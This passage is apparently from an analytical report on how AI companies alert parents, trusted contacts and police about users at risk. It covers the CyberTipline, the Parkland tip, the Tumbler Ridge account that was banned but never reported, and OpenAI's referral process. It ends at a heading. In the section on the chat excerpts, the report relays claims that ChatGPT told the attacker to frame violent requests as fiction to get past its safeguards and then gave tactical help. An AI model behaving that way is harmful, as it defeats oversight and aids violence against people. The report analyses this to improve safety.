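| Time | Hours after the flag, at launch | Review within an hour, as a goal |
| What it reveals | Only what the parent needs to protect the teen | That self-harm came up in a worrying way, with no chat details |
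| Who can switch it off | The parent can opt out of alerts, and learns if the teen unlinks the account | The user or the contact, at any time |

These alerts can go out on weaker evidence than a call to the police. Suppose that sending police to someone in danger does 20 times as much good as sending them to someone who is safe does harm. Sending them is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1/(20 + 1), or about 5%. If a message to a friend does half as much good but only a tenth of the harm, the ratio rises to 100 and the threshold falls to about 1%. OpenAI reasons similarly when it accepts that it will sometimes alarm a parent needlessly, because it considers that better than staying silent.

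A false alarm can still do harm, especially if the parent is the reason for the teenager's distress. The trusted-contact scheme reduces this risk by letting users choose whom to notify before a crisis, when they may be thinking more clearly. ChatGPT also warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. The user can then speak to the contact first, but a user who doesn't want help could apparently remove the contact instead.

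The alerts can be too slow. According to the Raine complaint, Adam uploaded his last image at 4:33 in the morning, and his mother found him a few hours later. Even if the software had recognised the image, an alert that took hours would have come too late, though one sent in the preceding weeks might have come in time. The one-hour goal for trusted contacts is better, but it covers only the review. The alert then goes out by email, text or app notification, which a sleeping person may not see until morning. Gaggle phones the school when a child seems to be in immediate danger, and OpenAI could phone the parent or contact in its most urgent cases.

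The alerts also reach only people who have set them up. In one of the newer lawsuits, the family of a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026 alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he wrote about suicide in late March. Parental alerts had been available for six months by then. The San Francisco Focal quotes his father as saying "We were not worried." Parents who see no danger have little reason to link an account. The most isolated adults may have nobody to nominate to receive alerts.

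OpenAI has reported "encouraging engagement from families" with its parental controls, but not how many alerts it has sent, how quickly they arrived or how many were false. Those figures would be easier to collect than the outcomes of Facebook's calls, because OpenAI could ask the parent or contact in a follow-up message.

### Whether self-harm needs a different rule

OpenAI's distinction between self-harm and threats to others rests better on whose life is at stake than on privacy. Privacy alone can't justify it, because someone who tells ChatGPT about a plan to shoot a colleague is confiding just as privately as someone who describes a plan to die. But the colleague hasn't agreed to the risk and may not know about it, while a suicidal user can still accept or refuse help. Police who respond to a planned attack may also protect a third person, whereas a visit meant to save a suicidal user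 puts that same user at risk, and the size of that risk is unknown.

There are also too many suicidal users for police to visit them all. In the same interview, Altman estimated that as many as 1,500 people a week may talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then die by it. About 1.2 million people a week discuss suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT, so even if his rough estimate is right, only about one in 800 of them dies. Calling the police about all of them would be worthwhile only if a call about someone who would otherwise die did more than 799 times as much good as a call about anyone else did harm. Human reviewers could narrow the group, but if they referred just 1% of it, police would receive 12,000 reports a week, more than three times as many as Facebook made in its whole first year of calling first responders.

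None of this supports an absolute rule against calling for help. Even the 988 Lifeline, which also worries about trauma and deterrence, requires sending emergency help without consent as a last resort. The argument that a suicidal person can choose help later is weakest once an attempt has begun, because the person may not survive to choose it and crisis counsellors seldom managed to lower the risk enough by talking.

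A user at risk of suicide may also be a danger to others. The coordinated lawsuits include a case of murder and suicide, and the Colorado pupil whose school had rated him a low risk killed another pupil before killing himself. If a company's software labels such a user "self-harm" and sends the case to a team that never contacts the police, the company could miss the threat to others. Reviewers of self-harm cases therefore need to check whether anyone else is in danger and be able to pass the case to the team that handles violence.

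Under a defensible rule for adults, the chatbot would first offer help, and the company would then contact the user's trusted contact. It would call emergency services only if the user appears to have begun an attempt or to be about to, and nobody closer can reach them in time. It would ask for an ambulance, or a mobile crisis team where one is available, and give responders only the location and the facts they need. Since OpenAI often doesn't know where a user is, ChatGPT would have to ask, as a crisis counsellor does. If the user refuses to answer, the company would have to decide whether an approximate location is good enough to send anyone.

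## Mass reporting: the US CyberTipline and the FBI tip line

When a company reports a user, whoever receives the report has to read it, judge how urgent it is and find the person. Two American systems have done this on a large scale for years. Technology companies report child sexual abuse to the CyberTipline, and the public reports threats and suspected federal crimes to the FBI's national tip line.

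### The path from company to detective

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that gets most of its money from the US government, has run the CyberTipline since 1998. Federal law (18 U.S.C. 2258A) requires American companies to report child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, when they become aware of it on their services. Since 2024 they must also report the online enticement and sex trafficking of children. No federal law similarly requires them to report a planned shooting.

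Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), of the Stanford Internet Observatory, interviewed 66 people for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, including police officers, NCMEC staff, platform employees, prosecutors and defence lawyers. They explain that the law does not require companies to search for child sexual abuse material. Telegram, which did not search for it, submitted no reports in 2023.

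A company that does find something sends NCMEC the file or chat with whatever it knows about the user. NCMEC tries to work out where the user is, and sometimes who the child is. If the user is in a known part of the United States, the report usually goes to one of 61 regional Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which investigate it, pass it to a local police department or close it. NCMEC sends reports about users abroad to foreign police, and reports about users it cannot locate to federal agencies.

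### What 21 million reports contain

The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. According to the campaign group Fight the New Drug, NCMEC attributes the drop to changes in how companies report, including a feature that bundles reports of viral content, and not to a fall in abuse. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counted 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 from companies. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) found that reports grew roughly linearly over a decade, largely because the number of social media accounts grew.

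The number of reports also depends on whether the law lets companies scan. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026) records that reports for EU countries fell by about 58% when EU law first stopped companies from scanning voluntarily, in December 2020. A temporary exemption later allowed scanning again but expired in April 2026.

Just over 300 companies sent reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the total. Only 9% of reports concerned users in the United States. Fewer than half of the images were unique, because the same pictures circulate for years. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, to the police as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

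Companies often leave out information the police need. In more than 10% of the industry's reports, NCMEC could not tell where the offence had happened, so it could not choose a police force to send the report to. NCMEC publicly named 12 companies for which this was true of more than half their reports, including Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, and X.AI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

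Another on the list, Amazon AI Services, sent more than 1.1 million reports of suspected CSAM that it had detected in data for training AI models. These made up over 70% of all reports linked to generative AI. The reports may have satisfied the law, but none contained information about an offender or victim that the police could act on. NCMEC credits Amazon and X.AI with significant improvements in early 2026.

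*Meta not helpful on cybercrimes, New Mexico justice official says* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a sergeant in the state's child-exploitation unit testified in February that Meta was unhelpful in dealing with cybercrime. His department was suing Meta, so he was not a neutral witness, but officers from other places told the Stanford researchers much the same about platforms in general.

### Why police cannot tell which reports are urgent

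Grossman and colleagues' main finding is that two reports can look nearly identical to a police officer but lead to very different results. Both might concern a user who uploaded one illegal image, but investigators may find nothing more in the first case and discover in the second that the user is abusing a child. One officer said that many big cases came from single-file reports with the lowest priority rating.

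Officers don't have time to investigate every report. A task force detective may be responsible for 2,000 a year, or about eight every working day, and establishing who has jurisdiction over one report can take several subpoenas. Estimates of the share that lead to an arrest in the United States range from 5% to 7.6%. Officers look for names they recognise, such as those of registered sex offenders or local teachers, but many reports contain no real name, and one interviewee suggested that choosing which to investigate involves guesswork.

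Companies have little reason to withhold weak reports. In 2024, a company that failed to report a file later judged illegal risked a $300,000 fine, while over-reporting cost it almost nothing. An employee of a platform that had recently begun reporting told researchers, "It's best to over-report, that's what we think". Police therefore receive pictures of adults and old memes that people share as jokes or in outrage. One viral meme caused NCMEC's first day with a million reports.

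Some of the errors come from software that nobody checks. One company automatically reported many files that its AI tool had wrongly identified as abuse. NCMEC wrote to point this out, but so gently that the company did not realize how serious the problem was. The company investigated only after learning that it would appear on a public list of companies whose reports were unusable.

Better feedback from the police would help. NCMEC's system has a form for telling a company what became of its report, but overworked officers seldom fill it in. One platform that had sent about five reports in recent years, each checked by hand, never heard back. Another tracks whether the police later serve it with a warrant, which is a rough sign that someone is investigating. An AI company could do the same for its referrals with very little effort.

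The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches by the government, and a company that searches its users' files on the government's instructions may count as a government agent. A court could then exclude the evidence. NCMEC and the police therefore avoid telling companies plainly how to improve their reports, and some companies limit their contact with the police. An AI company would be wise to write its own criteria for flagging and referring users, even if it asks the police what they find useful.

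### What a report should contain

The researchers' advice to platforms is practical. A report is easier to act on if it gives:

- whatever the company knows about the offender and the victim, including where they are;
- the internet address from which the user uploaded the file, since the address of an old login may lead nowhere;
- the file or the chat itself, because a digital fingerprint alone is not enough;
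- the time of the incident, and what the company means by that time.

The company should also mark suspected memes and AI-generated images, and state whether an employee viewed the specific file being reported. This last detail matters because, after several court decisions, NCMEC stopped opening files that no one at the company had confirmed viewing, and many police officers now get a warrant before opening them. The most serious cases then wait in the queue with the others because nobody has yet seen what the files contain.

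Companies disagree about whether to include their suspicions in reports. One officer kept receiving reports about accounts that seemed to have been hacked. The platform listed the dates of password changes without explaining why, so the officer felt obliged to investigate the original owners. He said he could have given these reports low priority if the platform had written that it thought the account was hacked. Some employees refuse to include their suspicions because a wrong guess could damage a prosecution. Another platform describes its suspicions in detail and repeatedly asks the police to verify them, and officers find its reports exceptionally helpful.

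This approach suits threats even better, because a threat referral always includes a judgement. An AI company can write that the user described a plan over three weeks, that reviewers considered whether it was fiction and decided it wasn't, and that they don't know whether the user owns a gun. An officer who learns only that a chat "violated our violence policy" would have to redo the whole investigation.

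The company must also keep the evidence. In 2024 the law required platforms to preserve reported material for 90 days, and detectives often reached a report after the platform had deleted it. Soon after the study, Congress extended the period to a year in the REPORT Act. Some warrants never arrive because the police send them to an outdated fax number or email address. The researchers recommend a shared address for correspondence with NCMEC, so that messages do not go to an employee who has left.

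### A father's medical photographs

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied them to Google's cloud storage, and Google's software flagged them. The company disabled his account two days later and reported him to NCMEC, which passed the case to the police. The New York Times reported the case in August 2022.

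San Francisco police obtained a warrant for his Google data and concluded that he had committed no crime. The investigator could not reach him because Google had shut off his email and phone service. Google did not restore the account even after the police cleared him, and he lost years of messages and family photographs.

The software correctly recognised a picture of a naked child but was wrong about why it was taken. A human reviewer at Google made the same mistake, because the image alone did not show that a nurse had asked for it. The father could have explained this quickly, as the Tennessee girl could have explained her joke. Asking the user is harder when a company suspects a planned attack, since the question may warn the attacker. The police can still ask, provided the company hasn't cut off the only way to reach the user. A company that bans someone and refers them to the police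 on the same day should at least tell the police how to contact them.

### Checking an image and predicting an attack

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image is CSAM even if nobody has catalogued it, which hash-matching can't do. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Precision would nearly double, because about the same number of correct flags would come from roughly half as many flags overall. At fal, an early partner, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM.

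OpenAI also published the classifier's error rates, which Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call a rare step in this field. They point to the disturbing result that the classifier's main signal caught about 61% of abuse images tagged as showing a Black child, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images are representative, the classifier would miss Black victims two and a half to four times as often as others. Developers of rival classifiers have published no such figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether theirs do better.

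OpenAI could measure this because NCMEC gave it access to material from past cases. An analyst can compare an image with a definition, and a second analyst can check the first one's decision. NCMEC's staff review an image at least three times before adding its fingerprint to the list they share with companies. Some images are still disputable, for example when the person's age is unclear, but the picture usually contains the evidence needed to decide.

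Assessing a threat means predicting what someone will do, and no collection of past chats has reliable labels for who would have attacked. Even with images, police can confirm that a file is illegal and still not know which uploader is abusing a child. A threat referral depends entirely on this kind of judgment about the person, so the precision of an image classifier is a poor guide to how good threat referrals can be.

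One of OpenAI's conditions for using the classifier does carry over. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that an organisation must have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. According to the Raine complaint, OpenAI had no such arrangement for self-harm.

### The Parkland tip

On 5 January 2018, a woman who knew a 19-year-old in Florida phoned the FBI's tip line. She spoke for more than 13 minutes, giving his name and describing his guns, his wish to kill people and his disturbing social media posts. She said she feared he would shoot up a school. Forty days later he killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland.

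The FBI acknowledged two days after the attack that its staff should have treated the call as a potential threat to life and sent it to the Miami field office. The person who took the call found an earlier tip, from September 2017, about a YouTube comment in which someone using the same name wrote of becoming a school shooter. Agents had closed that case without identifying the author. The call-taker consulted a supervisor, and they closed the new tip too. In 2022 the US government agreed to pay $127.5 million to settle claims by victims and their families.

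The tip had almost everything that the Stanford researchers ask for in a report, and the FBI's Miami office could have received it a month late and still had more than a week to act. The failure was a single decision at a centre that handled more than a million calls and online tips a year, almost none of which were useful to investigators.

The FBI afterwards added staff and supervisors, changed its training and tightened its review of threats to life. The centre is now called the National Threat Operations Center. Later audits still found problems with how the FBI handled tips. In 2023 GAO, the congressional audit office, concluded that the bureau had not consistently followed its own rules for processing tips before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The Justice Department's inspector general examined 327 cases of suspected child sexual abuse in 2024 and flagged 42 for the FBI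 to review again, some because they showed no sign of recent work. Both audits covered much more than the intake centre, so they don't measure how well it now performs.

An AI company that reports a user to a national tip line is in the same position as the Parkland caller: it would record the referral as made and would not learn that someone had closed the case the same day. A receipt from the tip line would not help, since the FBI did receive the Parkland call. The company needs confirmation from an officer who can send someone to the user, so it should also contact the local police whenever it knows where the user is. Direct contacts agreed in advance, such as those OpenAI has promised Canadian police, make this much quicker.

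A report can be lost at each hand-off. If reports pass through three offices and each office wrongly drops 5% of the urgent ones, about 14% of urgent reports would never reach an officer who could act (1 − 0.95³). If the company follows up every referral that no officer has confirmed, and the second attempt fails as often as the first, the loss falls to about 2%. With some 15 referrals a week, OpenAI could easily make those calls. The wait before calling should depend on the threat, perhaps an hour if the user has threatened to act tonight and a day or two if the user has given no date.

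## Tumbler Ridge: the account that was banned but not reported

The FBI received the Parkland caller's warning and closed the case, but police received no warning from OpenAI before a ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the user's account for violent content in June 2025, eight months before the killings. It considered telling Canadian police about the user at the time but decided against it.

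### The sequence of events

Local police already knew the attacker. Officers of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had gone to the family home several times because of her mental health, and she had been hospitalized more than once under the province's Mental Health Act. Police had also removed firearms from the house. According to Global News (2026), officials said this happened "a couple of years ago", and the owner got the guns back by petitioning a court. Officers last visited in spring 2025, over concerns that included self-harm.

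In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection flagged the ChatGPT account of the shooter, then 17, for "furtherance of violent activities" (AP, 2026). Staff reviewed the account, and the company banned it without contacting the RCMP. She later opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, her former school, where she killed five pupils aged 12 and 13 and a 39-year-old educational assistant before killing herself.

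Published death tolls differ. The RCMP counts eight victims, while JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) gives nine deaths because it includes the attacker. Some early reports also counted a wounded survivor among the dead. Another 27 people needed treatment for injuries, two of them for gunshot wounds.

OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the attack, a police spokesman confirmed in AP's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The public learned of the June decision on 20 February, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported it and OpenAI confirmed the main points.

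### What OpenAI confirms and what it disputes

OpenAI and the plaintiffs suing it agree that software flagged the account, that people reviewed it, and that the company chose to ban it rather than refer it to the police. They disagree about what the reviewers concluded and who made the decision. No court has yet tested the allegations in the last column.

| Point | OpenAI's account | Press reports | Plaintiffs' allegations |
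| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content of the June chats | "Furtherance of violent activities" | Gun violence scenarios over several days, with a famous mall as the target | Gun violence and planning of an attack |
| Reviewers' conclusion | No "credible and imminent planning" | Some of about a dozen employees wanted to tell the police | A credible threat to real people, with a recommendation to alert the RCMP |
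| Who decided | Not the head of global affairs, and with no regard to public relations | Company leaders | The global affairs team overruled the safety team, and Altman ratified the decision |

The figure of about a dozen employees comes from the *Journal*, as cited in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), a page by Edelson PC, the law firm that represents the families. Mother Jones (2026) also describes a staff debate that company leaders settled.

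The allegation about public relations first appeared in September 2026. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, for the broadcaster NPR, that one complaint attributes the decision to the head of global affairs, or someone under him, "on information and belief". Plaintiffs use that phrase for something they believe but cannot yet prove directly. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the executive was involved. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him and set the standards for referrals.

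If the investigators recommended a referral and executives with other concerns overruled them, OpenAI needs to change who has the final say. If everyone applied the written threshold faithfully, OpenAI needs a different threshold. In its February letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI promised to change its criteria, which fits its account of what happened but would do little to prevent a repeat if the plaintiffs are right.

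Staff reportedly disagreed about whether to tell the police. If several trained people who had read the chats thought the police should know, real danger was probably much more likely than with an ordinary flag, whichever side prevailed. A company could treat such a disagreement as a reason to bring in an outside threat assessor before closing the case.

### The reports on what the chats contained

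Little about the chats was public until 24 September 2026, when Mother Jones published what it presented as excerpts, without disclosing its sources. According to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), the magazine reported that OpenAI closed the first account because the user had sought advice about mass killings at a famous real mall. On the second account, ChatGPT reportedly told her how to get violent requests past its safeguards by presenting them as fiction, then gave her tactical information. Another Mother Jones article in November described ChatGPT's help with a home-made weapon part.

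OpenAI did not respond to the news agency's requests for comment on the September article. In a December court filing, it accused the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026) states that OpenAI admitted the attacker had discussed "the attack" with ChatGPT. In its February statements, OpenAI admitted only to violent content that did not amount to credible and imminent planning. According to Mother Jones, the June chats concerned a different target from the one she attacked. That makes the June decision not to report her easier to understand, though it doesn't make her any less dangerous.

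### Why "credible and imminent" failed

OpenAI told AP that it refers a user when there is "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". But in a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained the June decision by saying that reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold. A person can pose a serious risk without typing a plan, and a reviewer looking for planning will tend to look for a target, a method and a date. O'Leary wrote that the revised criteria allow for users who never discuss them, which suggests that the old criteria relied on them too heavily.

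The imminence requirement was the clearest failure. A reviewer who judged in June that the attack was not imminent was correct, because it was eight months away. Since the threshold required both conditions, that judgment was enough to rule out a referral, however dangerous the user was.

Whether a user meets the threshold for referral can depend on the period reviewers consider. Suppose, hypothetically, that reviewers had given the user a 10% chance of attacking someone within a year, with every week equally likely. The chance for the coming week would be about 0.2%. If the company refers anyone above 1%, it would refer the user based on the yearly figure but not the weekly one. Using the yearly figure makes sense only if a police visit in June could have a lasting effect, such as keeping guns out of the house.

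The credibility test could also mislead reviewers. A famous mall is a far-fetched target for a 17-year-old in a remote town who, according to US prosecutors, didn't know how to drive. Reviewers who asked whether this user would attack that mall could reasonably have answered no. But threat assessors ask whether a person is moving towards violence, and someone who can't carry out one plan may switch to another that they can.

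Evidence from another case suggests that this happened at Tumbler Ridge. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged a man in Washington state with conspiring in the shooting. Their complaint quotes messages from 6 January 2026 in which the attacker asked whether he would report her if she planned to attack her old school instead of a mall. She had apparently still been considering a mall attack in January, as she had in the summer. She attacked the school five weeks after those messages.

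There are still reasons to require imminence. It limits how many people's private writing reaches the police, and the US emergency exception, where it applies, also requires urgency. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI also told the *Globe and Mail* that referring users too often could cause "distress" to young people when officers turn up unannounced. That is a real drawback, though in this case officers had already been to the house several times, which OpenAI presumably didn't know.

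These reasons support caution, but they don't justify closing a case just because the danger isn't immediate. When a threat has no date, the company has time to read more of the account, look for linked ones and consult someone trained in threat assessment. Imminence is a good guide to how fast the company should work, but requiring it for every referral excludes people who prepare for months.

### The second account

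After the ban, OpenAI could no longer monitor the first account, and the attacker returned using another. OpenAI already had a system for finding people who return after a ban for violent activity. O'Leary acknowledged that the system missed the attacker and that the company found the second account only after the attacker's name became public. The name, or information that came with it, evidently helped OpenAI find within days an account that its software had not connected to the banned one.

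OpenAI's later defence makes the failure more striking. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a second-hand account of the court filing, reports the company's claim that ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. This is evidence that the safeguards often worked. But if even a tenth of the refusals occurred on the second account, ChatGPT declined her requests there more than 180 times and nobody at the company recognised a user it had already banned. A running count of refusals would be an easy way to pick out accounts for human review, though some novelists and researchers would also score highly.

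OpenAI also said that the attacker disliked updates it made to ChatGPT in autumn 2025, wrote that she would use another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. If she did move, the new provider would presumably have known nothing about the ban. Stricter safeguards can reduce the help a company gives a dangerous user, but they can also make it less likely to notice what the user is planning, because the user may leave.

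### OpenAI's letter of 26 February 2026

O'Leary wrote two days after Canadian ministers had met the company about the shooting. She made four main promises:

- OpenAI would keep strengthening its referral criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack.
- It would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, so that information about a potentially violent user reaches them quickly.
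- ChatGPT would direct users in distress to help in their own country or region.
- OpenAI would get better at detecting banned users who return, and would periodically review the thresholds of its automated systems.

She also wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the June 2025 account to the police if it found it now. This is a substantial concession, since the same evidence would lead to the opposite decision. Yet the letter still describes the standard as "imminent and credible risk". The attack was eight months away in June, so if the new criteria would catch this account, "imminent" must now cover dangers with no known date. OpenAI should say so openly, because a reviewer who takes the word literally could repeat the June decision.

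The direct contacts would not have changed OpenAI's decision not to call anyone, because they save time only once a company has decided to refer a conversation.

O'Leary dated some of the changes to "several months" before the letter, so OpenAI seems to have begun loosening its criteria before the shooting. It still had information about the banned account, which it gave to the RCMP afterwards. If it had applied the new criteria to old borderline cases, it might have found this one in time. Whenever a company lowers its threshold, it could review the cases it nearly referred, starting with the most recent. There can't be many of them if a dozen people debated each one.

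### What a referral in June 2025 could have led to

A referral would have told the RCMP that the attacker had spent several days describing gun violence against other people, which OpenAI knew and police apparently did not. Officers already knew about the teenager's mental health, her self-harm and history of crises, and the guns police had found in the house. Either set of facts might have looked manageable without the other.

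The police could have interviewed her and her mother, asked for another psychiatric assessment or tried to remove the guns again, but they or the health service had already tried versions of all three. She had received weeks of treatment in 2023, and the household had got its guns back. She had also dropped out of school at about 14, so no school threat assessment team could keep in touch with her. A June visit might have ended as another mental health call, with nobody responsible for checking on her in the autumn.

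How much a second seizure could have achieved depends on facts that remain in dispute. The New York Times (2026) reports that the attacker took two guns from her home. In February the RCMP's commanding officer in the province said that police had never seized either of the firearms believed to have been used. Voiceonline (2026) reported that the origin of the main weapon was unknown. But a court filing that came to light in November alleges that police had returned a gun she later used.

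A relative told the *Globe and Mail* that the seized guns were returned only about a month before the shooting. If that is right, the household did not have them in June 2025, and a report from OpenAI then would have been a strong argument against returning them. The shooter's mother held a valid firearms licence, so a court that knew only about her daughter's self-harm could have decided that requiring locked storage was enough. Evidence that the daughter was writing about shooting strangers would have been harder to dismiss. This seems the most plausible way a referral could have prevented the attack, though it would not have done so if the weapons came from somewhere else.

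If OpenAI had referred the account, officers with a violence report on file could also have taken the next call from the house more seriously, and the company would have had more reason to search for a second account. Prosecutors allege that the man in Washington state discussed preparations with the attacker from November 2025 and tried to talk her out of the attack, but never contacted the police. A report from OpenAI might therefore have been the only warning the police received from anyone who had read her plans.

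None of this shows that a referral would have saved the eight victims. An estimate of a one-in-ten chance seems defensible, but so do much higher and lower estimates. Even a one-in-ten chance of preventing eight deaths matters a great deal if the company has good reason to think this particular user is dangerous.

### The accounts that never led to violence

Anyone who reads the June chats today knows what happened in February, so the warning looks clearer than it was. To the reviewers, the account may have resembled hundreds of others from people who were angry, ill, writing fiction or trying to shock the chatbot. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many such accounts it banned in 2025 without telling the police, or how many of those users later hurt someone, and O'Leary's letter gives neither figure.

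Whether the account should have been reported depends on how many similar accounts there were, and that number is missing. Suppose one user in a group of similar accounts will go on to kill eight people, and a referral has a one-in-ten chance of preventing it. Referring the whole group saves 0.8 lives on average (8 × 0.1). If the group contains 100 accounts, that is one life saved for every 125 referrals. If it contains 10,000, it is one for every 12,500, and the harm from mistaken police visits could outweigh the benefit. Calling the June decision plainly wrong therefore assumes that the group was fairly small.

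The reported debate among OpenAI employees is the best reason to think the account stood out. About a dozen people can't debate every violent chat, and some of them reportedly favoured telling the police before anyone knew the outcome, so their concern wasn't a product of hindsight. But OpenAI hasn't said how often staff have such debates. If they argued over 50 accounts a month and one user in several years became a killer, their concern was much weaker evidence than it now seems.

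OpenAI could test its new criteria without relying on hindsight by mixing the June account with a few hundred others banned in the same period and removing anything that identifies it. Reviewers who don't know which account is the attacker's would then apply the criteria to the whole set. The results would show how many other accounts OpenAI would have to refer to catch this one. Referring the attacker and five others would be a clear improvement, but referring her along with half the set would mostly leave the police to work out who is dangerous.

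### The apology and the lawsuits

In April 2026 Sam Altman published a letter to the people of Tumbler Ridge, saying he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police to the banned account. That month seven families sued the company and Altman, accusing them of failing to warn the authorities and of aiding and abetting the shooting. On 2 September another 30 people who had been at the school, including pupils, teachers and a principal, filed similar suits in federal court in San Francisco.

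British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, which he called inexcusable (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The province itself then sued OpenAI, Moon (2026) reported on 22 September in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The Mother Jones article two days later prompted calls in Canada to change the Criminal Code.

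OpenAI first contested where the cases should be heard. It filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers argued that any legal action should take place in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

The company also tried to keep the chat logs secret. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal them in full, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She ordered the release on 8 December of court filings that quote the conversations, with guidance on making weapons removed, and postponed a decision on the complete logs. She noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. She said a central issue was how ChatGPT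 responded to someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues".

Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. The finding concerned only OpenAI's argument for sealing, so it doesn't settle whether the Act covers chatbots. But it suggests that an AI company can't assume the Act applies when it explains why it didn't share a chat with the police.

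On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. According to Bot Mutiny, it said it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. This argument is compatible with Altman's apology, since a company can regret a decision it was legally free to make. If the court accepts the argument, the suits may end before the plaintiffs obtain the internal records that could show who overruled whom in June 2025.

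A coroner's inquest may also address some of the same questions. British Columbia's chief coroner ordered it in March to examine the events before the shooting, including the part AI played. Unlike lawsuits against OpenAI alone, an inquest can consider the banned account together with the police visits, the hospital stays and the returned guns.

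## OpenAI's referral process since Tumbler Ridge and a 2026 arrest in Florida

OpenAI relaxed its referral criteria some time after June 2025, when it banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account without telling the police. On 28 April 2026 it published an outline of its current process. A month later, sheriff's deputies in Florida arrested a man over threats that OpenAI had reported, and the case records cover most of the steps from the chat to the sentence.

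### The process in the April outline

OpenAI wants reviewers of flagged conversations to judge whether the user broke the rules and whether the user may commit violence, considering the user's behavior over time. OpenAI bans users who broke the rules badly enough, and also tries to close their other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. Cases where the user may become violent go to investigators. A ban alone is still the usual outcome, because most enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only OpenAI and the user.

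The reviewer can also dismiss a flag or lower its priority. Lowering the priority may be riskier, because reviewers may never return to a case at the back of a long queue, even though nobody decided to close it.

Investigators see only a "limited subset" of cases and assess overall risk with structured criteria, presumably a fixed set of questions like those in school threat assessment. Fixed questions make it harder for a single lurid message to decide a case, but raters using the school method still disagreed on three threats in ten. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

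The newer criteria relax the requirements for what a user has to write, but not for how close the danger has to be. Read literally, they would still exclude someone who describes in detail an attack planned for next summer.

Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to appeal a referral to the police. Such an appeal would usually come too late, because the user may not know about the referral until the police arrive.

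### What OpenAI has not published

The outline leaves out the criteria, any time limit for each stage, the number of reviewers and investigators, and the error rate at each stage. OpenAI also does not explain who can overrule an investigator, which is the point in dispute in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits.

There is a fair reason to keep the detailed criteria private, since someone planning an attack could word their messages to avoid them. The 988 Lifeline publishes its definition of imminent risk and the steps its counsellors must take, but most of its callers want help and have less reason to evade the rules. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the other items, because a median waiting time or an error rate would give an attacker almost nothing to exploit. OpenAI already publishes a one-hour goal for reviewing alerts to a suicidal user's trusted contact, but it has set no public goal for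 reviewing a threat to kill someone else.

Some of the missing documents may become public through a criminal investigation of OpenAI that Florida opened in April 2026 over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Prosecutors subpoenaed the company's policies and training materials on threats to others, threats to self and the reporting of crime, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. The subpoena covers March 2024 to April 2026 and asks for the date of every change. Those dates would show when OpenAI relaxed its threshold for referring users to police. The company has said only that this happened "several months" before February 2026.

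### From the chat to the sheriff

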